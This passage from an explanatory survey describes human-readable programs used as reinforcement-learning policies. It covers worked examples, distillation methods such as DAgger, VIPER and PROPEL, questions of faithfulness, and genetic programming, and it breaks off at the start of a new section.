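# Human-readable programs as reinforcement-learning policies

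## What does it mean to write an agent's policy as a program?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a game, a simulated car or a robot arm. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In most current work the policy is a neural network, a long chain of additions and multiplications that uses numbers learned in training, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the agent will do. A smaller line of research replaces the network with a short program, which can be a formula, a set of if-then rules, or a few lines of code. Researchers call these "programmatic policies" or simply program policies.

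### One agent in a square

Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2024), in *Human-Readable Programs as Actors of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-Moderated Evolution*, tested their method on a toy navigation task called SimpleGoal. The agent is a point in a 1-by-1 square, and its state is its position (x, y). An action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. The environment multiplies each by 0.1 and moves the agent that far horizontally and vertically. The goal is the corner where both coordinates are below 0.1, and a forbidden square covers the middle, where both coordinates are between 0.4 and 0.6. After every step, the agent receives a reward equal to ten times the decrease in its distance to the goal. Reaching the goal adds 10 and ends the episode. Entering the forbidden square also ends it, with a reward of −10. Otherwise, the episode ends after 50 steps.

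The agent should maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards in the episode, with later ones counting for less. The return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If the agent is three steps from the goal and gains 0.1 of distance each time, it collects 1, 1 and 11, and with γ = 0.9 the return is 1 + 0.9 + 8.91 = 10.81. The difference between reward and return matters even in this task, because an agent that starts in the far corner and heads straight for the goal collects good rewards for a few steps and then runs into the forbidden square.

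Many learning methods therefore train a critic, a function Q(s, a) that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The critic learns by correcting itself after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α sets the size of the correction. If the old estimate was 5, the reward 1 and the estimate for the next step 6, then with γ = 0.9 the better guess is 1 + 5.4 = 6.4, and an α of 0.1 moves the estimate from 5 to 5.14. In an actor–critic method, the policy is the actor. It picks the actions, and the critic's estimates show how to improve them. Once training ends, the actor alone determines what the agent does. A program policy therefore has to replace the actor, but the critic can stay a neural network because nobody needs to read it.

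A policy stored as a neural network is hard to read. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car. It had three layers of 600 nodes each, besides some smaller ones, and two fully connected layers of that size have 360,000 weights between them. A person could do any one of the network's operations by hand, but Deproost and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the number of operations and the seemingly arbitrary values in them. No single weight stands for a wall, a bend or anything else a reader could name.

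### The forms a program policy takes

The learning problem is the same whether the policy is a neural network or a program. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) defines it as a search for the policy with the highest expected return within a class of policies Π. That class can be all the policies a network architecture produces under different weight settings, or all the programs a language's grammar permits.

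The plainest members are algebraic formulas. One of the programs that Deproost and colleagues printed for SimpleGoal sets the horizontal action, after simplification, like this:

```
a[0] = -cos(cos(y))
```

For heights y between 0 and 1, the inner cosine lies between 0.54 and 1, and the outer one between 0.54 and 0.86. A reader with a calculator can therefore confirm that the agent always moves left, by 0.054 to 0.086 per step, and a little faster near the top of the square.

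A decision tree is a nest of if-then tests with an action at the end of each branch. The following tree, made up for illustration, takes the SimpleGoal agent to the corner from any permitted starting point and keeps it out of the forbidden square:

```
if y < 0.1: left
elif 0.4 <= x < 0.6 and y > 0.5: left
else: down
```

Each test in an ordinary tree checks one variable. An oblique tree tests weighted sums, for example `if 0.8*x - 0.6*y > 0.1`. One such test cuts the square along a slanted line, which an ordinary tree can only approximate with a staircase of horizontal and vertical cuts. But the reader has to do arithmetic to know which branch applies.

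Formulas and trees of this kind have no memory: the same position always produces the same action. According to *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024), most early work on program policies stayed with such stateless programs, and programs with an internal state can be harder to learn. A state machine has one, in the form of modes. Rajabpour and colleagues give an example, adapted from earlier work by Inala and colleagues, in which a car has to leave a parking space between two others. Its first two modes look roughly like this:

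```
mode 1: drive forward, steer left; if gap_in_front <= 0.30, go to mode 2
mode 2: drive back, steer right
```

The car alternates between a forward mode and a reverse mode until it has cleared the car in front, and then a third mode straightens it. The car may drive forward or back up with the same gap ahead, depending on the mode. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) extends this idea by using a separate readable program for each mode.

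Programs with loops are the closest to what a programmer would recognise as code. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, worked with Karel, a grid world in which an agent walks between walls and picks up or puts down markers. In one task the agent earns reward for adding a marker wherever one already lies, and a loop of about this shape captures the behaviour:

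```
while frontIsClear():
    if markersPresent(): putMarker()
    move()
```

A decision tree cannot express repetition on its own, so it can only select one action at each step. The loop specifies the whole procedure, whatever the corridor's length.

### A program that drives a car

The best-known example in this literature combines two of these forms: it is a small tree with a formula at the end of each branch. Verma and colleagues obtained it by a search that imitated their racing network. It controls acceleration (a separate one-line program steers), and in slightly lighter notation than theirs it reads:

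```
if 0.001 - TrackPos > 0 and 0.001 + TrackPos > 0
then 3.97*(0.44 - RPM) + 0.01*sum(0.44 - RPM) + 48.79*(RPM_before - RPM)
else 3.97*(0.40 - RPM) + 0.01*sum(0.40 - RPM) + 48.79*(RPM_before - RPM)
```

`TrackPos` is the car's position relative to the centre line of the track, and `RPM` is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. Both halves of the condition hold exactly when `TrackPos` lies between −0.001 and 0.001, so the program tests whether the car is almost perfectly centred.

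Each branch is a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard engineering device for holding a quantity at a target. The proportional term multiplies the present shortfall, target minus engine speed, by 3.97. The integral term adds up the shortfalls over the last five readings and multiplies the sum by 0.01, which corrects small errors that persist. The derivative term multiplies the difference between the previous reading and the current one by 48.79, which counteracts rapid changes. The two controllers share all three multipliers and differ only in their target engine speed, which is slightly higher when the car is in the centre (0.44) than elsewhere (0.40).

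When the car is centred and the engine is steady at 0.40, the proportional term contributes 0.159, the integral term 0.002 and the derivative term nothing, so the command is 0.161. If the engine has just climbed from 0.39 to 0.40, the derivative term contributes −0.488 and the command turns negative. At these values, the program reacts mainly to how fast the revs are changing, and the integral term hardly matters. A reader can work this out by hand from the program, but not from a neural network's 360,000 weights.

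### What the language settles in advance

Researchers search only the programs that a domain-specific language allows. This is a small language made for one kind of task, and its grammar determines which programs can be written. For the car, Verma and colleagues narrowed a general policy language with a grammar they call a sketch, which allows PID controllers, conditions on sensor readings, and if-then-else to switch between controllers. They also limited the integral to five readings and the nesting to five ifs. They left open the constants, the conditions and the choice of sensors. The acceleration program uses two of the 29 available sensors.

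Much of the engineering knowledge in the result was therefore there before any learning took place. The search produced a PID controller because the grammar permits little else. Verma and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their comparisons shows how much the sketch contributed. When they searched the general policy language without it for twelve hours, they found no program that could finish the race on either of two tracks.

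Deproost and colleagues allowed much more freedom in the program's shape and much less in its length. Their language has addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials, minimum and maximum, a conditional and a few other operators, but no loops. A program consists of five genes, each an operator or a constant, and the agent needs one program per action dimension. The five-gene limit keeps the formulas short. Sines and cosines turn up in a task that has nothing to do with angles because the language includes them. The researchers note that a set of operators better suited to the domain would make the programs easier to interpret.

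The language also determines what the agent can perceive. A Karel program has five actions and five perceptions, such as whether the cell in front is clear, and it cannot refer to anything else on the grid. Rajabpour and colleagues stress this point because a network that receives the whole grid is solving a different problem from a program that receives five yes-or-no answers. Any comparison between the two must account for this difference.

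### Is the program the policy, or an account of it?

An "interpretable policy" can mean two things. The program may itself run and choose the agent's actions, or a neural network may choose them while the program serves as a surrogate model that explains the network. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them along these lines. Programs in the narrow sense account for only three of the 54 works he counts as understandable by their form, and five of the surrogate works.

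He places the racing program with the surrogates because it came from imitating a network. That is a reasonable way to sort methods, but it can mislead readers about the resulting program. When Verma and colleagues' program drives the car, its text is the policy and the network plays no part. Definitions of the task differ in a similar way. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026), the task is to approximate a target policy with a program, whereas Trivedi and colleagues ask for the program with the highest return and mention no target. To know what the agent will do, a reader needs to know whether the program or the network is running.

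*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the classic argument for running the readable program instead of the network. An explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is therefore wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when. The problem is worse for policies, since an agent acts many times in a row. If disagreements were independent, a program with 90% agreement would match its network through all 50 steps of a long SimpleGoal episode about once in 200 attempts.

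A simple model can match another model's outputs without computing them the same way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict rearrest. The newsroom ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that relied on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the score fairly well even though COMPAS may not use race at all.

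Rudin disputes the common objection that readable models perform worse, calling the supposedly necessary trade-off a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Her example is a three-rule model that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS using only age and past crimes. This is good evidence about classifiers on tabular data, but it does not necessarily carry over to control, where Verma and colleagues concede that their programs performed less well than the networks. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, also cautions against giving up predictive power for transparency that may only ease an institution's distrust of new methods.

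### Readability, simulatability and faithfulness

"Interpretable" has no agreed meaning, which was Lipton's main complaint, so it helps to separate its possible senses. One is the readability of the program's text. A program is readable if it is short, written in a notation the reader knows, and made of parts that mean something to that reader. Code does not always meet these conditions. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the same kind of policy. One is the line `action = policy.predict(s)`, which hides how the action is chosen. The other writes out three weighted sums of the car's position and velocity and takes the action with the largest sum.

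Simulatability is a person's ability to work out a policy's action for a given input from its text. Lipton distinguishes two senses of the term, following the computation for one input and understanding the model as a whole. A full decision tree ten tests deep contains 1,023 tests, but any single action requires only ten of them, so a reader could check one decision in a minute without understanding the overall strategy. Lipton therefore argues that trees and rule lists are not inherently interpretable, and that a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact network. He was writing about supervised learning, and Kohler and colleagues later applied both senses to policies. If the program has a state machine or a loop, the reader must also know which mode or line it has reached.

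People's ability to simulate a formula can be measured, though there is no standard protocol. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that scored people on multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. A high score would not make the formula meaningful, however. A person with a calculator can simulate −cos(cos(y)) without any explanation of why it takes the cosine twice, and nobody can give one. In the racing program, by contrast, 0.44 is a target engine speed. Lipton uses the term "decomposability" for this further property, that each part has an intuitive explanation.

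Faithfulness is how exactly the printed program matches the policy it is supposed to describe, or the policy that runs. A surrogate's faithfulness is always in doubt, while a program that is itself the policy should match perfectly, though rounding or tidying the text for print can introduce differences.

Three questions remain. The first is how to find such a program, since a small change to its text can alter the behaviour abruptly and there is no gradient to follow, as there is with a network's weights. The second is what a reader can learn from the text about the agent's behaviour, beyond its action for one input. The third is how much return the agent loses when the program replaces a network, and how faithfully the program reproduces that network's behaviour.

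## How is a program copied from a neural network, and what does the copy miss?

A search over programs has no gradient to follow, so many researchers first train a neural network using gradients and then copy it into a program, a process called distillation. The network is the teacher (also called the "expert" or "oracle"), and the program is the student.

Researchers first train the network with an ordinary reinforcement-learning method until its return is high. They then run it and record the state and the chosen action at every step. Finally, they fit a program to these pairs, for example with an algorithm that grows decision trees. Kohler and colleagues, who compared about 40,000 distilled policies in 2025, describe this as turning one reinforcement-learning problem into a series of supervised ones.

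Copying a network is a supervised problem, which is easier than searching for a high return directly because every recorded state comes with a target action. Researchers can compute a program's distance from the network state by state on stored data. To measure its return, they have to run it for whole episodes, and they can't tell from a low return which part of the program was at fault. Verma and colleagues tested their racing-car search with and without a network to imitate. With one, the search found a program that lapped the easier of two tracks in 1 minute 2 seconds. Without one, the best program took 2 minutes 7 seconds, and on the harder track twelve hours of search produced no program that could finish the race.

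*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) relies on the idea, from earlier work on model compression, that large networks may do better than simpler models because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. If so, a small program can represent a good policy that a direct search over programs would have missed.

### Why the student must visit its own states

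Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of distillation, fits the student once to the teacher's recordings. Suppose a trained network in SimpleGoal, the square with a forbidden block in the middle, always passes the block at a safe distance. The recordings then contain no positions right beside the block. A student that steers slightly wrong will drift into those positions, where it has no examples, and its next action may take it to a position even less like the recorded ones. Supervised learning assumes that new cases resemble the training cases, but policies violate this assumption because their actions determine which states come next.

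DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, corrects this with a loop:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a first program.
2. Run the program and record the states it reaches.
3. Compute the action the teacher would take in each of those states, and add these pairs to the data.
4. Fit a new program to all the data so far, and return to step 2.

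If the student drifts towards the forbidden block, the next round's data will include how the teacher would steer away from it. Verma and colleagues describe a steering program that heads for a wall, which their network never did. When they removed the step that adds this data and kept the rest of their method, the search found no program that could complete a lap on either track. This result comes from one simulator.

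DAgger has two drawbacks. Researchers must be able to query the teacher throughout training, so a fixed set of old recordings is not enough. The teacher's answers may also be poor in the states where the student needs them. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) points out that a teacher that is not globally optimal may make mistakes in states it rarely visits.

### Errors of equal size can have unequal costs

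Even with the right states, the researchers have to decide what counts as a good fit. For example, two programs might copy a network that steers a car with commands between −1 and 1. Across 100 states, the first program differs from the network by 0.1 in every state, while the second matches it exactly in 99 states and is off by 1.0 in the last. Both have a mean-squared error of 0.01 (100 × 0.1² / 100 for the first and 1 × 1.0² / 100 for the second). They are equally good by this measure, but only the second may drive the car into a wall, if its one bad state is the entrance to a bend.

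Other common measures do no better. The average absolute error is 0.1 for the first copy and 0.01 for the second, so the dangerous copy scores ten times better. Small errors can also do harm if they keep pulling to one side and add up. But the policy observes its position again at every step and can correct a small drift, whereas a crash ends the episode.

A critic can be used to score an error by the return it loses instead of by its size. If V(s) is the return the teacher gets from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) comes from the teacher's critic, then V(s) − Q(s, a) is the return lost when the student chooses action a and the teacher chooses every action after it. Bastani and colleagues prove that these losses, added up over the student's own episodes, equal on average the difference between the teacher's return and the student's. The sum has to run over the states the student visits, which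 is another reason to use DAgger's loop.

A standard tree-growing algorithm cannot minimise this sum directly. VIPER, the method Bastani and colleagues built, therefore uses an approximation. It collects data as DAgger does, but before growing each tree it draws a new sample from the data in which a state's chance of selection is proportional to

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where the minimum is over all available actions. This is the price of the worst possible mistake in that state. After a set number of rounds, VIPER returns the tree that performs best in validation.

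SimpleGoal shows the size of the effect, assuming the agent can only take full steps in the four main directions. Three steps from the goal, the return was 10.81. The worst action there is a step away from the goal, which gives a reward of −1 and leaves four steps to go. Its Q is therefore −1 + 0.9 × 10.73 = 8.66, and the state's weight is about 2. Beside the forbidden block, the worst action ends the episode with about −10. If the best return there is also between 10 and 11, the weight is about 20, so VIPER would draw this state nine or ten times as often as the first. The weight is crude, however, because a state with one disastrous action and three equally good ones gets its full weight even when the student only ever confuses the three good ones.

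Bastani and colleagues constructed a task in which choosing the student that disagrees least with the teacher means choosing one that earns nothing. The teacher earns a return of T in an episode of T steps, and there are only two possible students. One always goes left and earns nothing, although the share of steps on which it disagrees with the teacher shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. The other always goes right and earns almost T, even though it disagrees on a fixed share of steps however long the episode is.

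The practical benefit of the weighting is less certain. Bastani and colleagues report that VIPER's trees were ten times smaller than DAgger's and played perfectly on a version of the video game Pong, which helped with their main aim of proving properties of the policy formally. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) agrees that the trees are much smaller but finds that they still do not offer the best trade-off between size and performance. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that on the original Atari Pong, trees grown with and without the weighting did about equally well at a given number of nodes. They suggest that this may be because the teacher's Q-values were poorly estimated, or because their trees, unlike VIPER's, used slanted tests and limited the number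 of leaves instead of the depth. The weighting is computed from the Q-values, so poor estimates make it emphasize the wrong states.

### Searching for a program close to the network

Programs built from controllers and conditions lack the fast fitting algorithms that trees have, so Verma and colleagues devised Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS) for the racing program in 2018. The network drives one lap to supply the first recordings. NDPS then lists the program templates that the sketch allows, shortest first, and fills in their constants by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next values to try. The resulting programs behave roughly like the network. NDPS runs them on the track and starts from the one with the highest reward, because the outcome is quite sensitive to the starting point.

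In each later round, the current program drives a lap, and NDPS adds the network's action for each observation to the data, as in DAgger. NDPS then generates templates similar in structure to the current program, tunes their constants, and keeps the candidate whose actions have the smallest total distance from the network's. If the new program gets a higher reward than the previous one, the search continues. Otherwise, NDPS stops and returns the previous program.

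NDPS uses imitation to propose programs and reward to decide when to stop. The reward check matters because the distance simply adds up differences. In the example with 100 states, the copy that is slightly wrong everywhere would get a distance of 10 and the dangerous copy a distance of 1. The distance would therefore favor the dangerous copy, a mistake that a lap on the track would expose.

Its best programs were still slower than the network, taking 62 seconds against 54 on the easier track and 159 against 110 on the harder one. Either the search missed better programs or the language couldn't express any.

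### What no program in the language can express

The representation gap is the distance between the teacher network and the closest program the language permits. More data and computing time will not close it. Verma and colleagues noted from the outset that their language may not be able to express a high-performing network. In practice, the gap is hard to distinguish from a failed search, because an experiment shows only the total shortfall and nobody can try every program.

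One way to estimate the gap is to enlarge the language and see how much of the shortfall disappears. Kohler and colleagues did this in 2024. They plotted the decisions of a network trained on Pong and found that many of the boundaries between its actions ran diagonally through the space of game states. Ordinary decision trees cannot follow such boundaries, so they used oblique trees, which could also test the difference between two variables, such as the player's current and previous positions, to measure movement. With 64 nodes, the oblique trees matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games. Ordinary trees could not get close however many nodes they had, so the language was clearly the main obstacle here.

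The larger language needed more memory, because the number of differences grows with the square of the number of variables. Games with up to 200 variables exhausted the computer's memory until the researchers removed the variables that never change. Even with the larger language, the trees failed to control two simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Hopper.

Length is a restriction too, and *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* shows what happens when it is relaxed. The task is to swing a pendulum up and balance it, and the teacher is a small network with two layers of 24 nodes. After four rounds the search had found this program, where θ is the angle and v the angular velocity:

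```
torque = sin(θ) * cos(exp(sign(v - 1 + exp(cos(θ))^2)))
```

The program is simpler than it looks. Except at zero, the sign function gives 1 or −1, so the outer cosine is −0.91 or 0.93. The program multiplies sin(θ) by one of these two numbers, and the long expression inside only determines which. By round 56, the search had produced a program of 121 tokens (function calls and their arguments) that resembled the network more closely but was far harder to read. Its return was only slightly higher, so the differences it removed had hardly affected the agent's performance.

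### Moving the teacher towards the language

With a fixed teacher, researchers can only make the student better at imitating it. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, changed the teacher as well. Their method, PROPEL, alternates between two steps. In the update step, the policy is the current program π plus a correction from a neural network f:

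h(s) = π(s) + λ f(s)

Here λ is a small number that limits the size of the correction. PROPEL keeps the program fixed and trains the network by gradient descent, so that the combination h performs better than the program alone. In the projection step, it uses a DAgger loop to fit a new program to h. It then discards the old program and the correction, and starts the next round from the new program.

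The teacher in PROPEL always starts from something the language can express, so each projection should lose less than copying a network trained from scratch. Suppose the program's command for some state is 0.16 and the trained correction adds 0.04. The new program then has to produce 0.20, and the same formula with slightly different constants can probably do that. A network trained from scratch might command 0.70 in that state as part of a driving style that no formula in the language can reproduce.

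The paper also proves that projection errors do not accumulate from round to round. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy (roughly, a single bowl without separate dips), and the racing task may not satisfy this assumption. The proof also compares the result with the best program in the language, not the best network, so the representation gap remains.

In experiments with 25 random seeds per track, the programs from NDPS and the trees from VIPER, both older methods, crashed in exactly the same share of runs as the networks they imitated on each of five tracks, from 24% on the easiest to 92% on the hardest. PROPEL started from a slow, hand-written controller that never crashed. On the Ruudskogen track, where 68% of the networks crashed, PROPEL's programs crashed in 16% of runs and had a median lap time of 125 seconds, compared with 340 seconds for the hand-written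 controller.

That controller partly explains PROPEL's success. When PROPEL started from a trained network instead, it also failed on several tracks. On G-Track, where most networks did learn to drive, the median lap time was 79 seconds for the network, 94 for PROPEL's programs and 108 for NDPS's.

### Distillation in 2025 and 2026

Later work returns to teachers that researchers cannot query at will. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) fits a student to a single set of recordings. Each record contains a state, the teacher's action and the Q-value of every action. The student is a linear policy, which computes a weighted sum of the state's features for each action and turns these sums into probabilities.

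The objective has one term for return and another for the student's likeness to the teacher. The return term rewards the student for putting probability on actions with a high advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better an action is than the teacher's average behaviour in that state. The likeness term penalises squared differences between the student's and the teacher's probabilities, and a constant η sets its strength.

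As expected, the advantage term helped in a pole-balancing task with 100 actions, several of which applied the same force. Plain cloning counts the choice of an equivalent action as an error, but the advantage term does not, and students trained with it had higher and steadier returns. Plain cloning was enough in a task where a car rocks its way out of a valley, since small errors do little damage there.

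Dispoto and colleagues derive the two terms from a lower bound on the student's return. The bound multiplies the squared difference between the two policies by γ/(2(1 − γ)³), which is 450 when γ is 0.9. With that γ and rewards of at most 1, the return is at most 10, so the bound is informative only if the student is nearly identical to the teacher. In the control experiments, η was 0.01 or 0.001. The theory explains why both terms are there, but it does not guarantee how well the resulting policies perform. All the recorded states also come from the teacher, so this method again has the problem that DAgger solved.

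Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) wrote the program themselves in *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a genetic algorithm that searches for a hidden string of n bits using only the number of correct bits in each string it tries. In each round, the algorithm makes mutated copies of its best string, then makes crosses between the best mutant and the original. The policy uses the count f of correct bits to set the number of copies, the number of crosses, the mutation rate and a fourth parameter.

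The researchers trained networks for several string lengths, plotted their choices on common axes and looked for patterns. The networks made one mutant per round until about 95% of the bits were correct, and afterwards roughly as many as an existing theoretical rule prescribes. They made about twice as many crosses as the rule. The resulting program is:

```
mutants = 1 if f/n <= 0.95 else sqrt(n/(n-f))
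crosses = 2 * sqrt(n/(n-f))
mutation_coefficient = 0.001 if f/n <= 0.95 else 1
```

The fourth parameter showed no clear trend, and the program keeps it constant. When 990 of 1,000 bits are correct, the program calls for 10 mutants and 20 crosses. An automatic tuning tool then adjusted the constants. The two thresholds hardly changed, but the factor of 2 rose to 4.9.

For string lengths up to 40,000, the theoretical rule needed about 6.9 evaluations per bit, and the strongest earlier method about 5.8. The hand-written program needed 5.0 and its tuned version 4.7. This comparison left out the networks the program was copied from, so it doesn't show whether the program beat them. In separate tests on lengths from 500 to 2,000, networks that controlled all four parameters needed between 4.8 and 5.4. Each network had been trained for one length, whereas the program works for any length. The method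 requires a policy that people can plot. That was possible here because the state is a single number, but nobody could read the racing network's 29 sensors off a chart in the same way.

### A good policy can be a bad description

A copy can fail by getting less reward than the network or by misleading the reader about what the network does. The second failure doesn't matter if the program replaces the network as the policy, but it defeats the copy's purpose if the network stays in use and the program only explains it. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, distils an agent into a decision tree with DAgger to explain the agent, so any mismatch between the tree and the agent can end up in the explanation.

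The racing program drives decently, but it is a poor description of the network because it steers much more smoothly. Verma and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the steering commands over a race. It was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network on the easier track, and 0.25 and 0.90 on the harder one. Smoother steering is arguably an improvement, but a reader who took the program for an account of the network would not expect the network to swerve as it did.

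Nguyen and colleagues deliberately made their program differ from the networks it was copied from. Some of the networks started with a high mutation coefficient, lowered it and then raised it again. The researchers tried a program with this pattern, found it slightly worse and dropped it. They also chose a value of 0.001 for the early phase, which the networks could not have chosen because their lowest setting was 0.25. These choices are sensible for a program that will be run, but they make it inaccurate as a description of the networks.

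Dispoto and colleagues' largest experiment is harder to judge. They trained an expert to trade a financial asset and distilled it into a linear policy. Its weights amounted to a simple rule to buy if the best buying offers in the order book add up to more than the best selling offers, and sell if they add up to less. The rule makes economic sense and made a profit in a simulation without transaction costs. But the expert was a set of boosted decision trees that gave high importance to most of its input features, while the rule uses only two. Comparable profits do not show that the two make the same trades or have the same reasons for them. Rudin's warning about the model that reproduced COMPAS scores also applies here.

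Some remedies for the first failure can make the second worse. VIPER, for example, gives little weight to states where all actions earn about the same return. Suppose the network passes the forbidden block on the left and the student passes it below, with equal return. This difference doesn't matter if the program is deployed in place of the network. But a person who read the program to learn how to stay out of the network's way would expect it to pass below, and so would stand in the wrong place.

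The choice of states also depends on whether the program or the network will run. DAgger adds states that the student program visits, which is right if the program will run. If the network will run, the program needs to agree with it in the states the network visits. A fair test of a description would therefore run the network in new episodes, compare the program's action with the network's at every step, and report the worst disagreements along with the average.

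## How does evolutionary search find a program without a teacher?

Genetic programming needs only a way to score programs, whereas distillation needs a trained network, whose mistakes the program can inherit. Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, scores each one, and builds the next population by recombining the better programs and changing them at random. The score, or fitness, is usually the average return over several rollouts, which are runs of the program in the environment or in a simulator. John Koza described the method in a 1992 book, and researchers have used it to evolve controllers ever since.

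### A population of formulas

Most systems store a formula as a tree, with operators where the branches fork and variables or constants at the tips. Here are two made-up formulas for the horizontal action in SimpleGoal, the square where the agent has to reach the corner with small x and y:

```
A = (x - 0.5) * y
B = min(y, 0.2) - x
```

At x = 0.8, y = 0.6, formula A gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and formula B gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The environment multiplies actions by 0.1, so A moves the agent 0.018 to the right, away from the goal, and B moves it 0.06 to the left.

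Crossover cuts a branch off each parent and swaps the two. If the cuts fall at (x − 0.5) in A and at min(y, 0.2) in B, the children are:

```
C = min(y, 0.2) * y
D = (x - 0.5) - x
```

At the same position, C gives 0.12 and D gives −0.5. D gives −0.5 at every position because x cancels out, so it moves the agent left at a constant speed.

Mutation changes a single program. If it turns the 0.5 in D into 0.45, the output becomes −0.45 and the agent moves slightly more slowly. If it turns the last minus sign into a multiplication sign, the formula becomes (x − 0.5) * x, which gives 0.24 at the same position, so the agent moves right.

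A program can also be a flat list of symbols for a stack machine, which keeps a pile of numbers. Formula D becomes `x 0.5 - x -`. The machine goes through the list from left to right, putting the value of each variable or constant on top of the pile. At each operator, it replaces the top two numbers with the result. At x = 0.8, the pile holds 0.8, then 0.8 and 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.3 and 0.8, and finally −0.5. Crossover swaps stretches of two lists, which is simpler than swapping branches. But the swap can leave an operator with too few numbers on the pile, so the machine needs a rule for that case, such as skipping the operator.

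The first population is random. In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017), Hein, Udluft and Runkler draw a random depth for each program's tree and vary the length of its branches, because a population that starts with only small programs tends to converge too early. They choose each parent by tournament, drawing three programs at random and letting the fittest reproduce. The winner comes from the better half of the population seven times out of eight, so weaker programs still reproduce sometimes.

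In their system, crossover produces 45% of each new generation, and another 30% are new random programs. The rest are unchanged copies, simplified formulas, and good formulas with slightly altered constants. Small populations that ran for more generations often settled on a poor formula, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety.

### Why there is no gradient to follow

Gradient descent can sometimes tune the constants in a formula, but it cannot choose the operators. It works by changing a number slightly and following the improvement, and there are no small steps between a minus sign and a multiplication sign. Changing one symbol can also alter behavior abruptly, as when the mutation of D reversed the agent's direction wherever x is greater than 0.5.

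Small edits can change a program's behavior even more when they affect a loop. In the grid world Karel, `while frontIsClear(): move()` walks the agent up to the next wall. If the condition is changed to `noMarkersPresent()`, the agent may push against that wall until the episode ends. Other edits don't change behavior. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of replacing `repeat(2): move()` with `move() move()`.

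Some languages allow gradient descent. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* mentions one whose programs are equivalent to oblique decision trees. But languages with loops and internal states usually have many discontinuities, so researchers have to try discrete changes and see which ones help.

### Code that does nothing

Formula D uses five symbols to express −0.5. Evolved programs tend to accumulate needlessly long passages like this, a problem called bloat. Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* that bloat makes programs harder to read and edit, which undermines a main reason for using them.

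One common explanation is that useless code protects a program's offspring. If 15 of a formula's 20 symbols have no effect, a random cut hits a working part only a quarter of the time. The children of a padded formula are therefore more likely to perform as well as their parent.

Some published policies contain unnecessary code. A policy for a two-link pendulum in *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming* (de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven, 2024) has three memory variables, two of which affect nothing. A Karel program in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* includes the command to pick up a marker, although the grid for its task has no markers.

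The simplest remedy is a size limit. Hein and colleagues allow trees up to five levels deep, and de Vries and colleagues allow up to seven. De Vries and colleagues also subtract a penalty from the fitness for every symbol. With a penalty of 0.1, formula D loses 0.5 and the plain constant −0.5 loses 0.1, so the shorter of two identical policies scores higher. But researchers have to choose the penalty, and a high one can eliminate programs whose extra symbols improve the return.

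Algebraic simplification removes the useless code itself. Hein and colleagues find branches of the formulas that can be computed in advance, such as the sum of two constants, and replace each with its result. This also frees space under the depth limit for useful code. However, a rule that only combines constants would not simplify D, because its two x's sit on different branches.

Researchers can also keep the best program found at each size and discard any whose return a smaller program matches or beats. The remaining programs form a Pareto front, from which the user can choose without first fixing a trade-off between size and return. Hein and colleagues measure size by counting 1 for each variable, constant, addition, subtraction or multiplication, 2 for a division, 4 for functions such as the absolute value, and 5 for an if. They took these weights from a commercial program called Eureqa,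 and an expert who finds an operator hard to read can raise its weight. The weights are a convention and are not based on tests of what people understand.

Gumin and colleagues avoid bloat by not using evolution. They test programs in order of length, starting with the shortest. They also ban redundant forms, such as `if not b then P else Q`, which does the same as `if b then Q else P`. But the number of candidates multiplies with every added symbol, an objection Hein and colleagues raise against an earlier method that created all its candidate formulas in advance.

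### Formulas evolved on a model of the machine

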